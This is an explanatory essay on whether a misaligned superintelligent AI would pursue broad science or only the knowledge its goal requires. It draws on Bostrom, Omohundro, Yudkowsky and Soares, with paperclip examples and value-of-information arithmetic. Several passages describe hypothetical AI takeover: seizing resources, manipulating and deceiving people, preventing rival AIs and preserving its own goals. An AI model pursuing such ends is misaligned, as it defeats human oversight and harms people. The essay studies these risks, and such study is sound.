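# Whether a misaligned AI would pursue open-ended science or only the knowledge its goal requires

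## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to ask it

Philosophers and AI researchers who write about the long-term risks of AI often consider a future in which an AI with the wrong goals ends up in control. They mostly ask what would happen to people, but some ask whether such an AI would keep advancing science in general or learn only what its goals required. The debate draws on two ideas from the philosophy of AI, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis, but people who accept both still disagree about the answer.

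The standard example is an AI that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it has taken over the solar system, nothing can oppose it, and it has started turning the asteroids into wire. An AI this capable could study beetles, prime numbers or the first seconds of the universe, but it is unclear whether it would have a reason to. It plainly needs metallurgy. Arguably it needs cosmology too, since the expansion of the universe limits how much matter it can ever reach. The case for beetles is harder to make. An insect's shell might teach it something about light, strong materials, but an AI that can simulate materials directly arguably doesn't need the insect.

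Paperclips stand in for any goal that people would not have chosen. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). They don't expect a real AI to have a single, simple goal. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the book's online supplement, they predict preferences that are "wildly complex and only tangentially related to what they were trained for". The example of an AI that wants only paperclips is still useful, because it makes it easy to see which scientific knowledge a goal requires and which it doesn't.

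### Goals, and what follows from them

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers, or humanity, would want it to have. Such an AI need not be malicious or stupid.

A final goal, which some writers call a terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with a final one. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, uses the example of drivers headed to many different places. Nearly all of them will stop for fuel at some point, though none set out to buy fuel. Science can be either kind of goal. One person studies prime numbers because they are beautiful and another because a bank needs its messages kept secret, and the two may do identical work for long stretches.

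The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave its best-known statement in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By "intelligence" he means something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. In his deliberately silly examples, an AI might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely.

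Bostrom draws on David Hume to answer the objection that a sufficiently clever mind would notice that counting sand is pointless. Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. On that view, an AI could understand everything people believe about what is worthwhile and not be motivated by it. The thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right, because it would be enough if a sufficiently strong standing desire could override any motivation that came from beliefs. Bostrom also allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

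The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, and we can't infer from it which goals an AI will probably end up with. Since an AI that loves science and an equally intelligent AI that cares nothing for it are both possible, the thesis alone can't settle whether a misaligned AI would pursue open-ended science.

The instrumental convergence thesis is more useful because it yields predictions even when nobody knows the AI's final goals. In Bostrom's version, some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five categories: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals from being altered), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

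Bostrom credits the idea to earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro, who wrote of "basic drives" in advanced AI systems. But Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, even though filing one serves almost everybody's purposes. An AI might likewise run thorough experiments because they serve its goal, without anything resembling curiosity.

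Science isn't one of Bostrom's five categories, but two of them come close. One is cognitive enhancement, which covers better reasoning. Bostrom adds that, for similar reasons, agents will tend to value many kinds of information. The other is technological perfection, the search for more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values. Much of the dispute is about how much science an agent would do in pursuing these two. Bostrom sees no general reason to expect an agent to seek forms of cognitive enhancement that are useless for its goals, since it "might not value knowledge and understanding for their own sakes".

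A singleton is a single agent that faces no serious rival and can therefore settle policy for its whole domain, like the paperclip maker that owns the solar system. Assuming a singleton isolates the inquiry that the AI's own goals call for. An AI with competitors may also have to study whatever they are studying, just to avoid falling behind, but Bostrom notes that a singleton has no such arms-race reason to develop anything. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), thinks a huge variety of AIs with partly conflicting goals is more realistic than a single one that dominates everything, and in his picture competition never ends.

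### Breadth, duration and motive

The question "Would it keep doing science?" combines three others. Breadth is how many subjects the AI studies, duration is whether its inquiry ever ends, and motive is whether it studies things for their use or for their own sake. These can vary independently, as some odd examples from the literature show. It's easy to assume they go together, probably because they do in two familiar human types, the scholar who studies everything, for life, out of love, and the technician who learns one trade to get paid.

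In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has a billion galaxies and wants to eat tasty cheesecake, but can't work out in advance which cheesecake is the tastiest. It spends its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind, and it also investigates every technology with the slightest chance of helping. This inquiry is very broad, but its motive is wholly practical, and it ends when further improvements have become vanishingly small. The superintelligence then turns all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found.

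Bostrom's AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips is nearly the opposite case. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the AI has nothing better to do, it will keep testing and acquiring resources for more tests. Its motive is just as practical as the cheesecake eater's, but its inquiry never ends and concerns a single question.

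Loving a subject doesn't guarantee lasting interest in it either. Schmidhuber expects some AIs to stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". If their fascination depends on not fully understanding life, it would end once they did, even if it was sincere.

The pi calculator is harder to classify because it might pursue two kinds of inquiry. Its final goal is narrow and endless, and it learns something new with every digit, though few people would call the result a flourishing science. But calculating more digits requires faster computers and more energy, and Bostrom argues that such an AI would in many situations have reason to acquire physical resources without limit. It might therefore also run a much broader programme of research in physics and engineering, which it might one day finish. So we can't infer the breadth of an AI's science from the breadth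 of its final goal.

Goal-serving inquiry is inquiry that an agent pursues only as far as it expects the results to help with a final goal. Open-ended discovery is inquiry that covers a broad range of subjects and has no point at which it is finished. The two can overlap, because if useful findings never ran out, an AI with no interest in knowledge for its own sake would still be engaged in open-ended discovery.

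Leaving motive aside, the possible outcomes come to three:

- **Narrow from the start.** The AI studies the few subjects that bear on its goal and ignores the others. The inquiry may be short or, as with the endless recounting of paperclips, it may go on forever without widening.
- **Broad, then finished.** The AI investigates nearly everything for a time and then stops, perhaps on reaching technological maturity, a state in which it has developed nearly all the technology that is both physically possible and useful.
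- **Broad without end.** The AI keeps opening new subjects for as long as it exists.

During the early period, nobody could tell a broad inquiry that will end from one that won't, because both AIs would be building telescopes and particle accelerators. An inquiry that ends could also last a very long time. The cheesecake eater's million years of research is more than two thousand times as long as modern science has existed. That might satisfy somebody who mainly wants the big questions answered by someone, at some point, but it would not satisfy somebody who wants the inquiry to continue.

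### Why people ask

Part of the interest in this question comes from the hope that, if machines replace us, the future would at least be one of continuing discovery. The cosmologist Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, predicts that machines, not humans, will "most fully understand the world", with insights as far beyond us as string theory is beyond a mouse. He also warns in the essay that an AI's goals might be "utterly orthogonal to human wishes". Rees doesn't connect these two ideas, which are in tension because a machine whose goals have nothing to do with ours might also have no interest in fully understanding the world. His general outlook hasn't changed. The notes to a later podcast interview, The Trajectory's *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, describe his view of humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their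 own successors.

Schmidhuber is even more optimistic. He describes AIs that invent their own goals and experiments to find out how the world works, and he expects them to spread through the galaxy and eventually the reachable universe. He writes that humans won't play a significant role in this, and he is fine with that.

Such views have an audience. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. The organiser, Daniel Faggella, based his case more on consciousness and moral value than on science, so discovery is only part of what people hope for from a successor.

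*Varieties of Doom* values a universe colonised by AIs close to us in temperament, which learn actively and start from human culture, at about 70% of what humanity could have made of it. That figure holds even if the AIs had killed us, an outcome the essay calls an atrocity. The essay does not give similar value to a universe of paperclips. It then compares two imaginary buttons. One carries a 15% chance of a nuclear war that permanently ends industrial civilisation, and the other a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and goes on to settle the universe. The author would press the AI button if the successors were recognisably like us, and the war button if they were paperclip makers. The example shows how heavily such a judgment depends on predicting what the AIs would spend their time doing, though every figure in it is open to dispute.

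That prediction is a factual premise, and it doesn't follow from intelligence alone. In his conclusions Bostrom warns that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the final values "stereotypically associated with wisdom and intellectual development in humans". His list of these values begins with "scientific curiosity" and includes benevolent concern for others. He does think that people might, with deliberate effort, build a superintelligence that has them. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) proposes a programme for translating curiosity, surprise and understanding into objectives that a computer can calculate, though it is concerned with useful artificial scientists rather than misaligned AI. Bostrom's warning applies only to curiosity as a final value, and leaves open how much science an incurious AI would do as a means to something else.

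### Four answers

One answer is that almost any goal needs broad science, because better technology helps achieve almost any goal. Bostrom's category of technological perfection is the usual starting point, and *Instrumental Convergence* describes an AI that pushes its technology to the limits of what is physically possible, whatever it wants. A second answer, which Yudkowsky and Soares combine with the first, is that an AI stops inquiring when the expected gain from deciding with a new piece of information (its value of information) no longer justifies the time and resources needed to get it. A third, represented by Schmidhuber, is that advanced AIs would have terminal curiosity and value discovery for itself. The last is that no default can be predicted, so knowing that an AI is intelligent and misaligned tells us very little about which outcome would follow. Bostrom doesn't go nearly that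 far, but he cautions that convergent instrumental reasons don't make an agent's behaviour "easily predictable", since a superintelligence may find ways of pursuing the same ends that would not readily occur to us.

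## The case that almost any goal requires broad science

One argument for expecting a misaligned AI to do a great deal of science applies even if the AI doesn't like science. It has four premises: better technology serves most goals, technology depends on science, resources such as matter and energy also serve most goals, and improving technology makes resources so easy to collect that even marginal ones are worth having. Nearly all of this material comes from Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who mainly wanted to show that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could still be dangerous, rather than to answer a question about science.

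### From goals to technology, and from technology to science

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His 2007 talk, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, named four: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. His usual example is a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as it can. Anything the robot does, whether computing or building, takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do useful work), so using each joule more efficiently lets it play more chess.

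Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that an efficiency improvement takes resources only once, to discover and install, and then saves resources for as long as the system lasts. Suppose a discovery takes an amount C of resources and saves a fraction s of the resources R that an AI uses each year, for T years. The research is worth doing if s × R × T is greater than C, whether the AI wants to win at chess or make paperclips.

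For a large, long-lived AI, R and T are enormous. An AI that captured all the sun's output and then found a way to save one billionth of it would gain about twenty thousand times the power that humanity uses today. If an experiment that used as much energy as humanity uses in a year led to that saving, the AI would recover the energy in about half an hour. So a very small chance of a very small improvement could justify a large research programme.

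Bostrom makes much the same point about technological perfection. A software-only AI benefits from algorithms that run faster on its existing hardware. An AI whose goal involves building things benefits from engineering that produces a wider range of structures more quickly and reliably, with less energy and cheaper materials. He thinks a superintelligent singleton would probably develop molecular nanotechnology, or some better way of manufacturing, and spacecraft that can repair and copy themselves.

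Bostrom doesn't argue separately that technology rests on science, probably because it seems obvious, but Omohundro's examples support the claim. The chess robot described on his website, Self-Aware Systems, would study computer science and compiler design to improve its own code, and would study its hardware so that it could build a better version. It would also want to understand in detail how it works before changing its own software, because, as Omohundro (2009) notes in *AGI-08 Talk*, such a change affects its whole future, for better or worse.

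Technology often runs ahead of theory. People built steam engines before anyone had worked out thermodynamics, so perhaps an AI could also get by with tinkering. I think this objection is weaker for an AI that wants the best possible technology, the kind Yudkowsky and Soares predict in *Instrumental Convergence*. Tinkering can produce a better engine, but finding out how much better an engine could get requires knowing what physics allows.

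### Why even modest goals could lead to expansion

Omohundro's acquisition drive rests on the claim that more resources can help an agent better achieve almost any goal. Since most resources are in space, he expects almost any AI with a long time horizon to want space travel. In the Summit talk, he said, "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship." The argument also applies to abstract goals. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) recall an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, uses up the Earth to build supercomputers.

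Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that an AI without rivals would have use for only modest resources, perhaps enough to run its own mind and some virtual reality. With mature technology, an AI could turn raw matter and energy into almost anything it valued, or into faster computers, backups and defences. Resources would also become much easier to acquire. The descendants of one successful self-copying probe could gradually settle a large part of the observable universe with little further effort from the AI. Expansion could therefore be worthwhile even if the extra resources were worth very little to it.

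Bostrom considers an AI that values future resources less the later they arrive, discounting them at a constant rate, and finds no date after which discounting would make it stop expanding. Suppose each year's delay multiplies the value of anything by a factor δ, which is less than 1. A probe sent t years from now uses resources worth c and brings in resources worth v after a further d years. It is worth sending if δ^(t+d) × v > δ^t × c. Dividing both sides by δ^t gives δ^d × v > c, which doesn't depend on t. Discounting could still prevent expansion altogether, because with a small enough δ, not even the first probe is worth sending.

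Bostrom argues that even an AI whose final goal concerns only its home planet would have instrumental reasons to gather resources from the rest of the universe. It could build computers there to calculate better ways of using the planet's resources, and it could build ever stronger defences around the planet. Each improvement might be much smaller than the last, but additional resources would also keep getting easier to obtain, so Bostrom thinks the process might continue indefinitely.

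Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a theorem that fits this case. They divide a model universe into regions, each scored by its state, and the agent picks the plan with the highest total score. The agent is indifferent to a region if every possible state of it gets the same score. Suppose the agent can take resources from such a region without any lasting loss, and those resources allow a better plan for the other regions than any available without them. Then every optimal plan takes something from the region. The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is bigger than the most it could lose there.

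The theorem gives us reason to expect an agent to acquire resources, but little reason to expect it to do science. The agent in the model is more or less omniscient and already knows the laws of physics, so it has nothing to find out. The model treats technology as a resource that makes new actions possible, but the agent doesn't have to do experiments to invent it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a model of agents with limited minds might reveal further convergent goals, such as computing power and knowledge of logical truths that are hard to compute. Such a result would come closer to supporting the argument for broad science.

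Bostrom's other hard case is the AI that keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips. Suppose it starts with a doubt of ε, and each test halves that doubt. After n tests the doubt is ε/2^n, which is never zero, so one more test always raises the probability of success slightly. The AI would lose nothing it cares about by using up a galaxy to run that test. Bostrom's conclusion depends on the AI having no relevant downside to weigh against the test and no better action available. If it minded using resources even slightly, it would stop after some number of tests.

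This AI would soon have little reason to worry about miscounting, but it might still doubt whether its sensors and memory were reliable, and perhaps whether its whole world was a computer simulation. Bostrom separately says that a superintelligence might assign a significant probability to being in a simulation. An AI that wanted real paperclips might then study physics for signs of a simulation and try to work out who would run one, though Bostrom doesn't take the example this far. This inquiry would be wider than recounting, but everything the AI learned would still serve to answer one question about 32 paperclips.

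The example also assumes an AI that always prefers a higher probability of success. An AI satisfied with 99.9% could stop there. The economist Herbert Simon called accepting any option that is good enough "satisficing". Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that a satisficing AI would be safe, because it could get a good enough result by building a second AI that maximises. Other preferences also weaken the case for expansion. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's later book, mentions aversion to risk, short time horizons and goals that need few resources.

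### What a paperclip maximizer would study

These doubts about modest goals don't apply to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. The table lists what such an AI would plausibly need from seven fields. The entries are inferences from the four premises and do not come from Omohundro or Bostrom.

| Field | Probably needed | Probably outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Energy sources, thermodynamics, gravity, the limits on what anyone can build | Phenomena with no consequences at any scale the AI can use |
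| Materials science | Wire, strength, corrosion, building atom by atom | Materials suited only to human comfort or taste |
| Computing | Algorithms, compression, error correction, low-energy hardware | Design for human users |
| Mathematics | Probability, optimisation, whatever the physics calls for | Theorems it never expects to use |
| Cosmology | Where matter is, how much is reachable, how the universe will change | Details of the past that don't help predict the future |
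| Biology | Living things as raw material, fuel and a source of designs | Most natural history, including most of what we know about beetles |
| Other minds | People while they can interfere, the AI's own successors | Most history, anthropology and literary study |

Physics and computing are hard to separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes that the question of which functions are physically computable is tied to the foundations of physics. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) studies the time, energy, entropy and free energy that computation requires, and applies its measures to ordinary computers, quantum computers, living things, black holes and the universe. An AI that only wanted to plan its wire production using fewer computing resources could end up studying all of these subjects.

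Computing also gives the AI a practical reason to study cosmology. The online notebook *Physics of Computation and Information* states Landauer's principle, which says that a computer must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit of information it erases, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space today, it is a hundred times less. An AI planning a very large calculation would therefore want to know how cold the universe will get and whether it is worth waiting. It might also avoid releasing most of this heat, since a computation that can run backwards need not, in principle, increase entropy. Omohundro mentions this as a possibility that an AI would be driven to explore for the sake of efficiency.

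It's difficult to say in advance which mathematics will be useful. Prime numbers help people keep messages secret. A singleton would have nobody to keep secrets from, but it might use them to check that messages from its own outposts are genuine. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, an AI should shift effort towards whatever adds most to its expected success, until one more unit of effort would add the same amount everywhere. It would therefore keep proving theorems until the next one added no more than the extra memory or hardware it could have had instead.

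The case for biology is weaker. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that an average square metre of land holds around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in its biomass and receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. The biomass therefore holds only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and an AI could burn it without studying the species in it. The better reason to study organisms is to borrow their designs, at least until the AI's own are better. These designs could be useful for more than materials like the beetle's shell. Reilly and Lloyd think the limits of biological efficiency suggest new kinds of computer.

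A misaligned AI would have an urgent reason to study people at first. In *Instrumental Convergence*, the AI must avoid alarming anyone, hire people who don't realise what they are helping with, and prevent humans from building rival AIs. *Superintelligence 8*, another set of notes from the reading group, lists social manipulation and strategic planning among the abilities that would help an AI take control. In an example from Bostrom's book, the AI might simulate people to learn psychology and destroy the simulations when it had finished. Once humans could no longer interfere, the AI would have little use for this knowledge except to prepare for rivals or aliens.

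The paperclip maximizer would probably learn most of physics, engineering and computer science, and a good deal of mathematics, and it would know far more about them than we do. It would mostly leave out subjects that study particular things for their own interest, such as palaeontology, archaeology and much of natural history. It would still record particular facts when they mattered to production, such as which stars contained material it could use.

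Other goals would require different subjects. An AI that wanted as many species of beetle as possible, for example, would learn a great deal of natural history. If a real superintelligence had the complicated preferences that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, each preference could require subjects that making paperclips doesn't. I therefore expect nearly any ambitious goal to require a common core of physics, computing and engineering, along with other subjects that depend on the goal. We can use this argument to predict the core with some confidence, but not to predict which other subjects the AI would pursue or whether we would find them interesting.

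### Bostrom's own qualifications

Bostrom qualifies the argument by noting that a new technology takes more resources than those needed to invent it, because the agent must also learn to use it and fit it in with the technology it already has. Whether the result is an improvement also depends on whose goals we have in mind. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who opposed them may have had good instrumental reasons, since the looms made their skills obsolete.

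Knowledge also takes time and effort to acquire, and it uses storage and processing, so an agent may prefer to know less. Bostrom extends this reasoning to rationality, and he is less sure than Omohundro that an AI would correct its own irrationality. Omohundro describes someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so wastes fuel driving in circles. He expects a self-improving AI to look for flaws like this in itself and remove as many as its resources allow. Bostrom notes that a clever bookmaker could exploit an agent with incoherent beliefs, but an agent that doesn't expect to meet one loses little by keeping some of those beliefs.

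An agent with access to reliable expert advice may also need little knowledge of its own. This matters less for a singleton, because its experts would still have to do much of the same research, and it would have to build them or keep them alive.

The sea squirt is a more serious counterexample. As a larva it swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, since it has less need for complex information processing. An AI that had found the best design for a paperclip factory, and had settled everywhere it could reach, might likewise have less need for research, and could turn its laboratories into wire for more paperclips.

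Bostrom also gives five reasons why a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped. The singleton may foresee no use for the technology. Developing it may take more resources than it would return, particularly for an AI with a high discount rate. The singleton's final goal may rule out some line of research, as an AI that valued untouched planets might refuse to mine them for experiments. If the singleton isn't sure that it will stay united, it may avoid inventing things that would help one part of it rebel or make a breakup more destructive. And it may have made a binding promise not to develop something, which still holds when keeping it becomes inconvenient.

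If an AI had the resources of a star, I don't think resource limits alone would rule out much research with a measurable benefit. In the earlier calculation, a saving of one part in a billion took half an hour to recover as much energy as humanity uses in a year. But a discovery that would never improve any decision is worth nothing to a paperclip maximizer, however large its resources. The most important qualification on Bostrom's list is therefore the first, that the AI may foresee no use for something. How much this would narrow the AI's research depends on how well it can tell in advance which research will be useless.

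### Why broad research could still end

Omohundro's argument for research also favors doing it early, because an efficiency improvement helps from the moment the system installs it. He therefore expects AIs to work rapidly on improving their use of resources. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think that building research infrastructure would be one of a superintelligence's early goals. An AI following this reasoning would do as much research as it could early on, then use the results for the rest of its existence. The term "technological perfection" also suggests that an AI could finish this research.

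An AI could keep expanding after its research had ended. Bostrom expects the AI to stop expanding only when the accelerating expansion of the universe has carried everything that remains out of reach, and it might perfect its probes long before then. He says two inquiries could go on indefinitely, the home-planet AI's search for slightly better uses of its planet and the 32-paperclip AI's tests. Both could continue for as long as resources lasted without opening up a new science. To conclude that research would be both broad and endless, we would also have to assume that useful discoveries never run out.

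The argument doesn't give the AI a reason to value knowledge for its own sake, either. Omohundro includes creativity among his drives and suggests that music, love and poetry could arise from an AI's search for new ways to increase its utility. He doesn't explain how, and it's hard to see how a poem would help a paperclip maximizer once there were no people left to influence. Bostrom doesn't include creativity in his five categories.

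In his account, a rational system keeps a memory only because it may help with later decisions. It compresses less important memories, merges some into general models, and forgets those that no longer help. A paperclip maximizer might therefore spend a thousand years on nuclear physics, reduce the results to instructions for building reactors, and delete the rest to free up storage.

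## The case that inquiry would stop when it no longer pays

A paperclip maximizer might delete its notes on nuclear physics after judging that they won't improve any later choice. It can apply the same test to research it hasn't done yet. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to choose its research in roughly this way, so they think the research would eventually end.

### What a piece of information is worth

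Decision theorists value information by how much it improves an agent's choices. Let U be how well things turn out by the agent's own goals, a an action it could take, and x a possible result of an experiment. The value of seeing the result is then

VOI = Eₓ[ maxₐ E(U | a, x) ] − maxₐ E(U | a)

The first term is the value the agent can expect if it sees the result and then picks the best action for that result, averaged over the possible results by their probability. The second is the expected value of the best action the agent could choose now.

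Suppose the AI has metal for one production run, and its old process will reliably make 100 million paperclips. A new process is equally likely to make 120 million or 60 million. The new one averages 90 million, so without more information the AI would stick with the old one. A perfect test would let it switch only if the new process would make 120 million. Half the time it would get 120 million and half the time 100 million, for an average of 110 million. The test therefore adds an average of 10 million paperclips, and the AI should run it if doing so would reduce output by less than that.

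A less reliable test is worth less. If it gives the right verdict 80% of the time, a favourable verdict raises the new process's expected output to 108 million. The AI would then switch, so the test is worth 4 million. If the test is right only 60% of the time, a favourable verdict raises the expected output only to 96 million, and the AI would keep the old process whatever the verdict. This test is worth nothing to the AI, even though it provides evidence about the new process.

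In this model the value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. If that action is best whatever the result, the value is zero.

Bostrom draws both conclusions, but he warns that the model rests on idealizing assumptions that often fail in practice. One is that knowledge has no final value, which would be false of an AI that valued discovery for its own sake. Another is that other agents can't read the agent's mind. If a rival could read everything an AI knew, the AI might be better off not knowing which of its outposts was weakest. This second assumption probably matters less for a singleton.

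The formula also leaves out the resources the AI uses to get the information. Once we account for them, beetle research that could never change how the AI makes paperclips has negative value.

### When to stop trying new things

Exploration means trying untested options to learn about them, and exploitation means using the best option already known. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* explains the tradeoff with a row of levers that give rewards, like slot machines, and a player who doesn't have time to pull them all. The player should first try some levers to learn how much they vary, then keep pulling one of them until time runs out.

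Suppose each lever pays a fixed amount, with every amount between 0 and 1 coin equally likely, so one pull reveals what a lever pays. Let b be the best payout found so far, and let n be the number of pulls that will remain after the next one.

A new lever pays half a coin on average, so trying one costs b − ½ on that pull. It has a probability of 1 − b of beating the old best, and when it does, it wins by (1 − b)/2 on average. The expected improvement is therefore (1 − b)²/2 on each of the n remaining pulls. Trying a new lever is worthwhile if

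n(1 − b)²/2 > b − ½

A player who has found a lever paying 0.9 coins and has 1,000 pulls left should keep looking, since the search costs 0.4 coins and gains 5 on average. With only ten pulls left, the expected gain falls to 0.05 coins, so the player should stop. If the lever pays 0.99 coins, the player should stop even with 1,000 pulls left, but should keep looking with a million left.

If the player has to decide in advance how many levers to try, the best numbers are as follows.

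| Total pulls | Levers to try | Share of pulls spent exploring |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 44 | 4.4% |
| 1 million | 1,413 | 0.14% |
| 1 billion | about 44,720 | 0.0045% |

So a longer future justifies more exploration in total, but a smaller share of the time. An AI that expects to last for billions of years could do far more research than humanity ever has and still spend nearly all its time using the results. The example favors stopping, though, because one pull reveals exactly what a lever pays. If payouts are random, the player can never be certain which lever is best, and there are proofs that exploration should then continue forever, at an ever lower rate.

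### Repetition without boredom

Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to a paperclip maximizer in 2009. He expected it to put some resources into finding better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips, and the rest into doing those things. It might not make any paperclips until it had harvested for a long time. At each stage it would repeat the best method it had found so far. It would put a lot of effort into research early on, then shift effort to making paperclips as improvements became harder to find.

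Yudkowsky made this argument in a discussion of boredom, which he ranked with sympathy and consciousness among the human qualities most essential to a good future. People don't tire of breathing, and a scientist doesn't tire of changing her mind in response to evidence. Repetition bores them at a level between these, as when they play the same stage of a video game forever, and changing the colour of a few pixels wouldn't help much. He thinks evolution gave us this taste for novelty because exploring was useful, but that we now want novelty for its own sake.

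A person who had finished physics would probably want to start on something else, but a paperclip maximizer would not. If its factories already used the best possible method, running them for another trillion years wouldn't bother it.

Yudkowsky also points out that a good thinker may need less trial and error than we do, since it can rule out many options by reasoning. The same pattern could occur with goals much more appealing than paperclips. He imagines aliens who enjoy excitement but don't share our kind of boredom. They might spend their whole history replaying the most exciting level of the most exciting game they had found, while machines without consciousness searched for a better one.

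The cheesecake eater also ends up repeating its best result. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* contrasts the eater's vague goal with one that an AI could define exactly, such as making titanium cubes. The superintelligent eater can rule out sugar cubes by reasoning, since they clearly aren't cheesecake, but it has to taste the plausible recipes before it settles on one.

Whether this is the best plan depends on what the superintelligence wants. This one values cheesecakes by their number and tastiness, its tastes don't change once it has learned them, and it doesn't mind repetition. If the thousandth identical cheesecake tasted slightly worse to it than the first, it would have a reason to keep inventing new ones, so Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that every possible goal leads to repetition. They claim that an AI that didn't already care about novelty would have no reason to start.

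### Investigating things without being curious

Curiosity seems to have an advantage over calculating expected benefits when nobody can say in advance what a discovery would be good for. In an example from *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, someone digs up an odd patch of dirt just to find out what is there and discovers buried treasure. An AI that only calculated expected benefits would probably not have dug there.

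Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human curiosity already contains a rough estimate of what is worth investigating. Most of us would be very curious about a squawking noise in the bathroom, slightly curious about discoloured soil, and not at all curious about finding our hands still attached in the morning. Evolution shaped these reactions over millions of years because they tended to be useful.

An AI could make such estimates more deliberately. It could study past cases in which a seemingly pointless investigation turned out to matter, and work out how often looking into each kind of oddity was worth the effort. It might then investigate every squawk, but dig up odd patches of soil only when digging was easy. Textbook calculations of the value of information cover specific answers and their benefits, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a mind that understood the general idea could also estimate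 how likely a whole type of information was to become useful later.

On this view, pursuing knowledge only when it is useful could work better than human curiosity, which evolved long before science. People were satisfied for a long time with the explanation that Thor throws lightning when he is angry. Students today are often bored by the mathematics that explains lightning, even though it is much more useful. People also spend hours on puzzle games that teach them nothing they need.

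Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely decide what to investigate by a purely instrumental calculation, though they aren't certain. Training might leave an AI with some kind of curiosity, but they are more confident that it wouldn't have the specifically human kind.

This part of their argument implies that goal-serving inquiry would be broader than it first appears. An AI that had learned from experience that surprises are often useful would investigate small anomalies and set aside time for subjects that seemed unimportant. There is a separate dispute about how well any mind could estimate the value of research whose use nobody can foresee.

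### How much research would pay

Suppose a research project uses a share c of all the resources the AI will ever have. With probability p, it raises the efficiency of everything else the AI does by a fraction g. If the AI would produce 1 unit of paperclips without the project, it can expect to produce (1 − c)(1 + pg) with it. The project pays if that is greater than 1, which is the same as

pg > c/(1 − c)

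In the cheesecake example, the superintelligence spends one galaxy out of a billion, so c is one billionth and pg only has to be slightly greater. A one-in-a-thousand chance of improving efficiency by two parts in a million would be enough.

The energy from one galaxy would power a great deal of research. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Ord (2021) puts the power of the Milky Way's starlight at about 4 × 10³⁷ watts and the power humanity controls at about 12 trillion watts. At those rates, the galaxy's stars give off as much energy in one second as humanity would use in about a hundred million billion years.

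The same arithmetic makes even the study of beetles easy to justify. A million years of research at humanity's present rate of energy use would take about as much energy as the sun gives off in one second. If the AI's entire energy budget were one year of the Milky Way's starlight, the beetle research would be worthwhile if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of improving efficiency by one part in a billion.

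An AI still wouldn't study a subject with no expected use, since pg would be zero and couldn't justify using any resources. But it would rarely be certain at the start that a subject was useless. It might at least scan the world's insects before it took the Earth apart, because it couldn't recover the information afterwards. If a million years of beetle research then produced nothing useful, it would lower its estimate of p for the next million, and it would eventually stop.

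How soon research stops being worth the resources it uses depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose each round of research uses up one galaxy out of a billion, and the first round makes everything 10% more efficient. The table compares three possibilities for the later rounds.

| Gain from each round after the first | Rounds worth running | Share of galaxies spent on research |
|---|---|---|
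| Half as much as the round before | 27 | 0.0000027% |
| 10% divided by the number of the round | about 91 million | about 9% |
| Always 10% | all until about ten galaxies are left | almost all |

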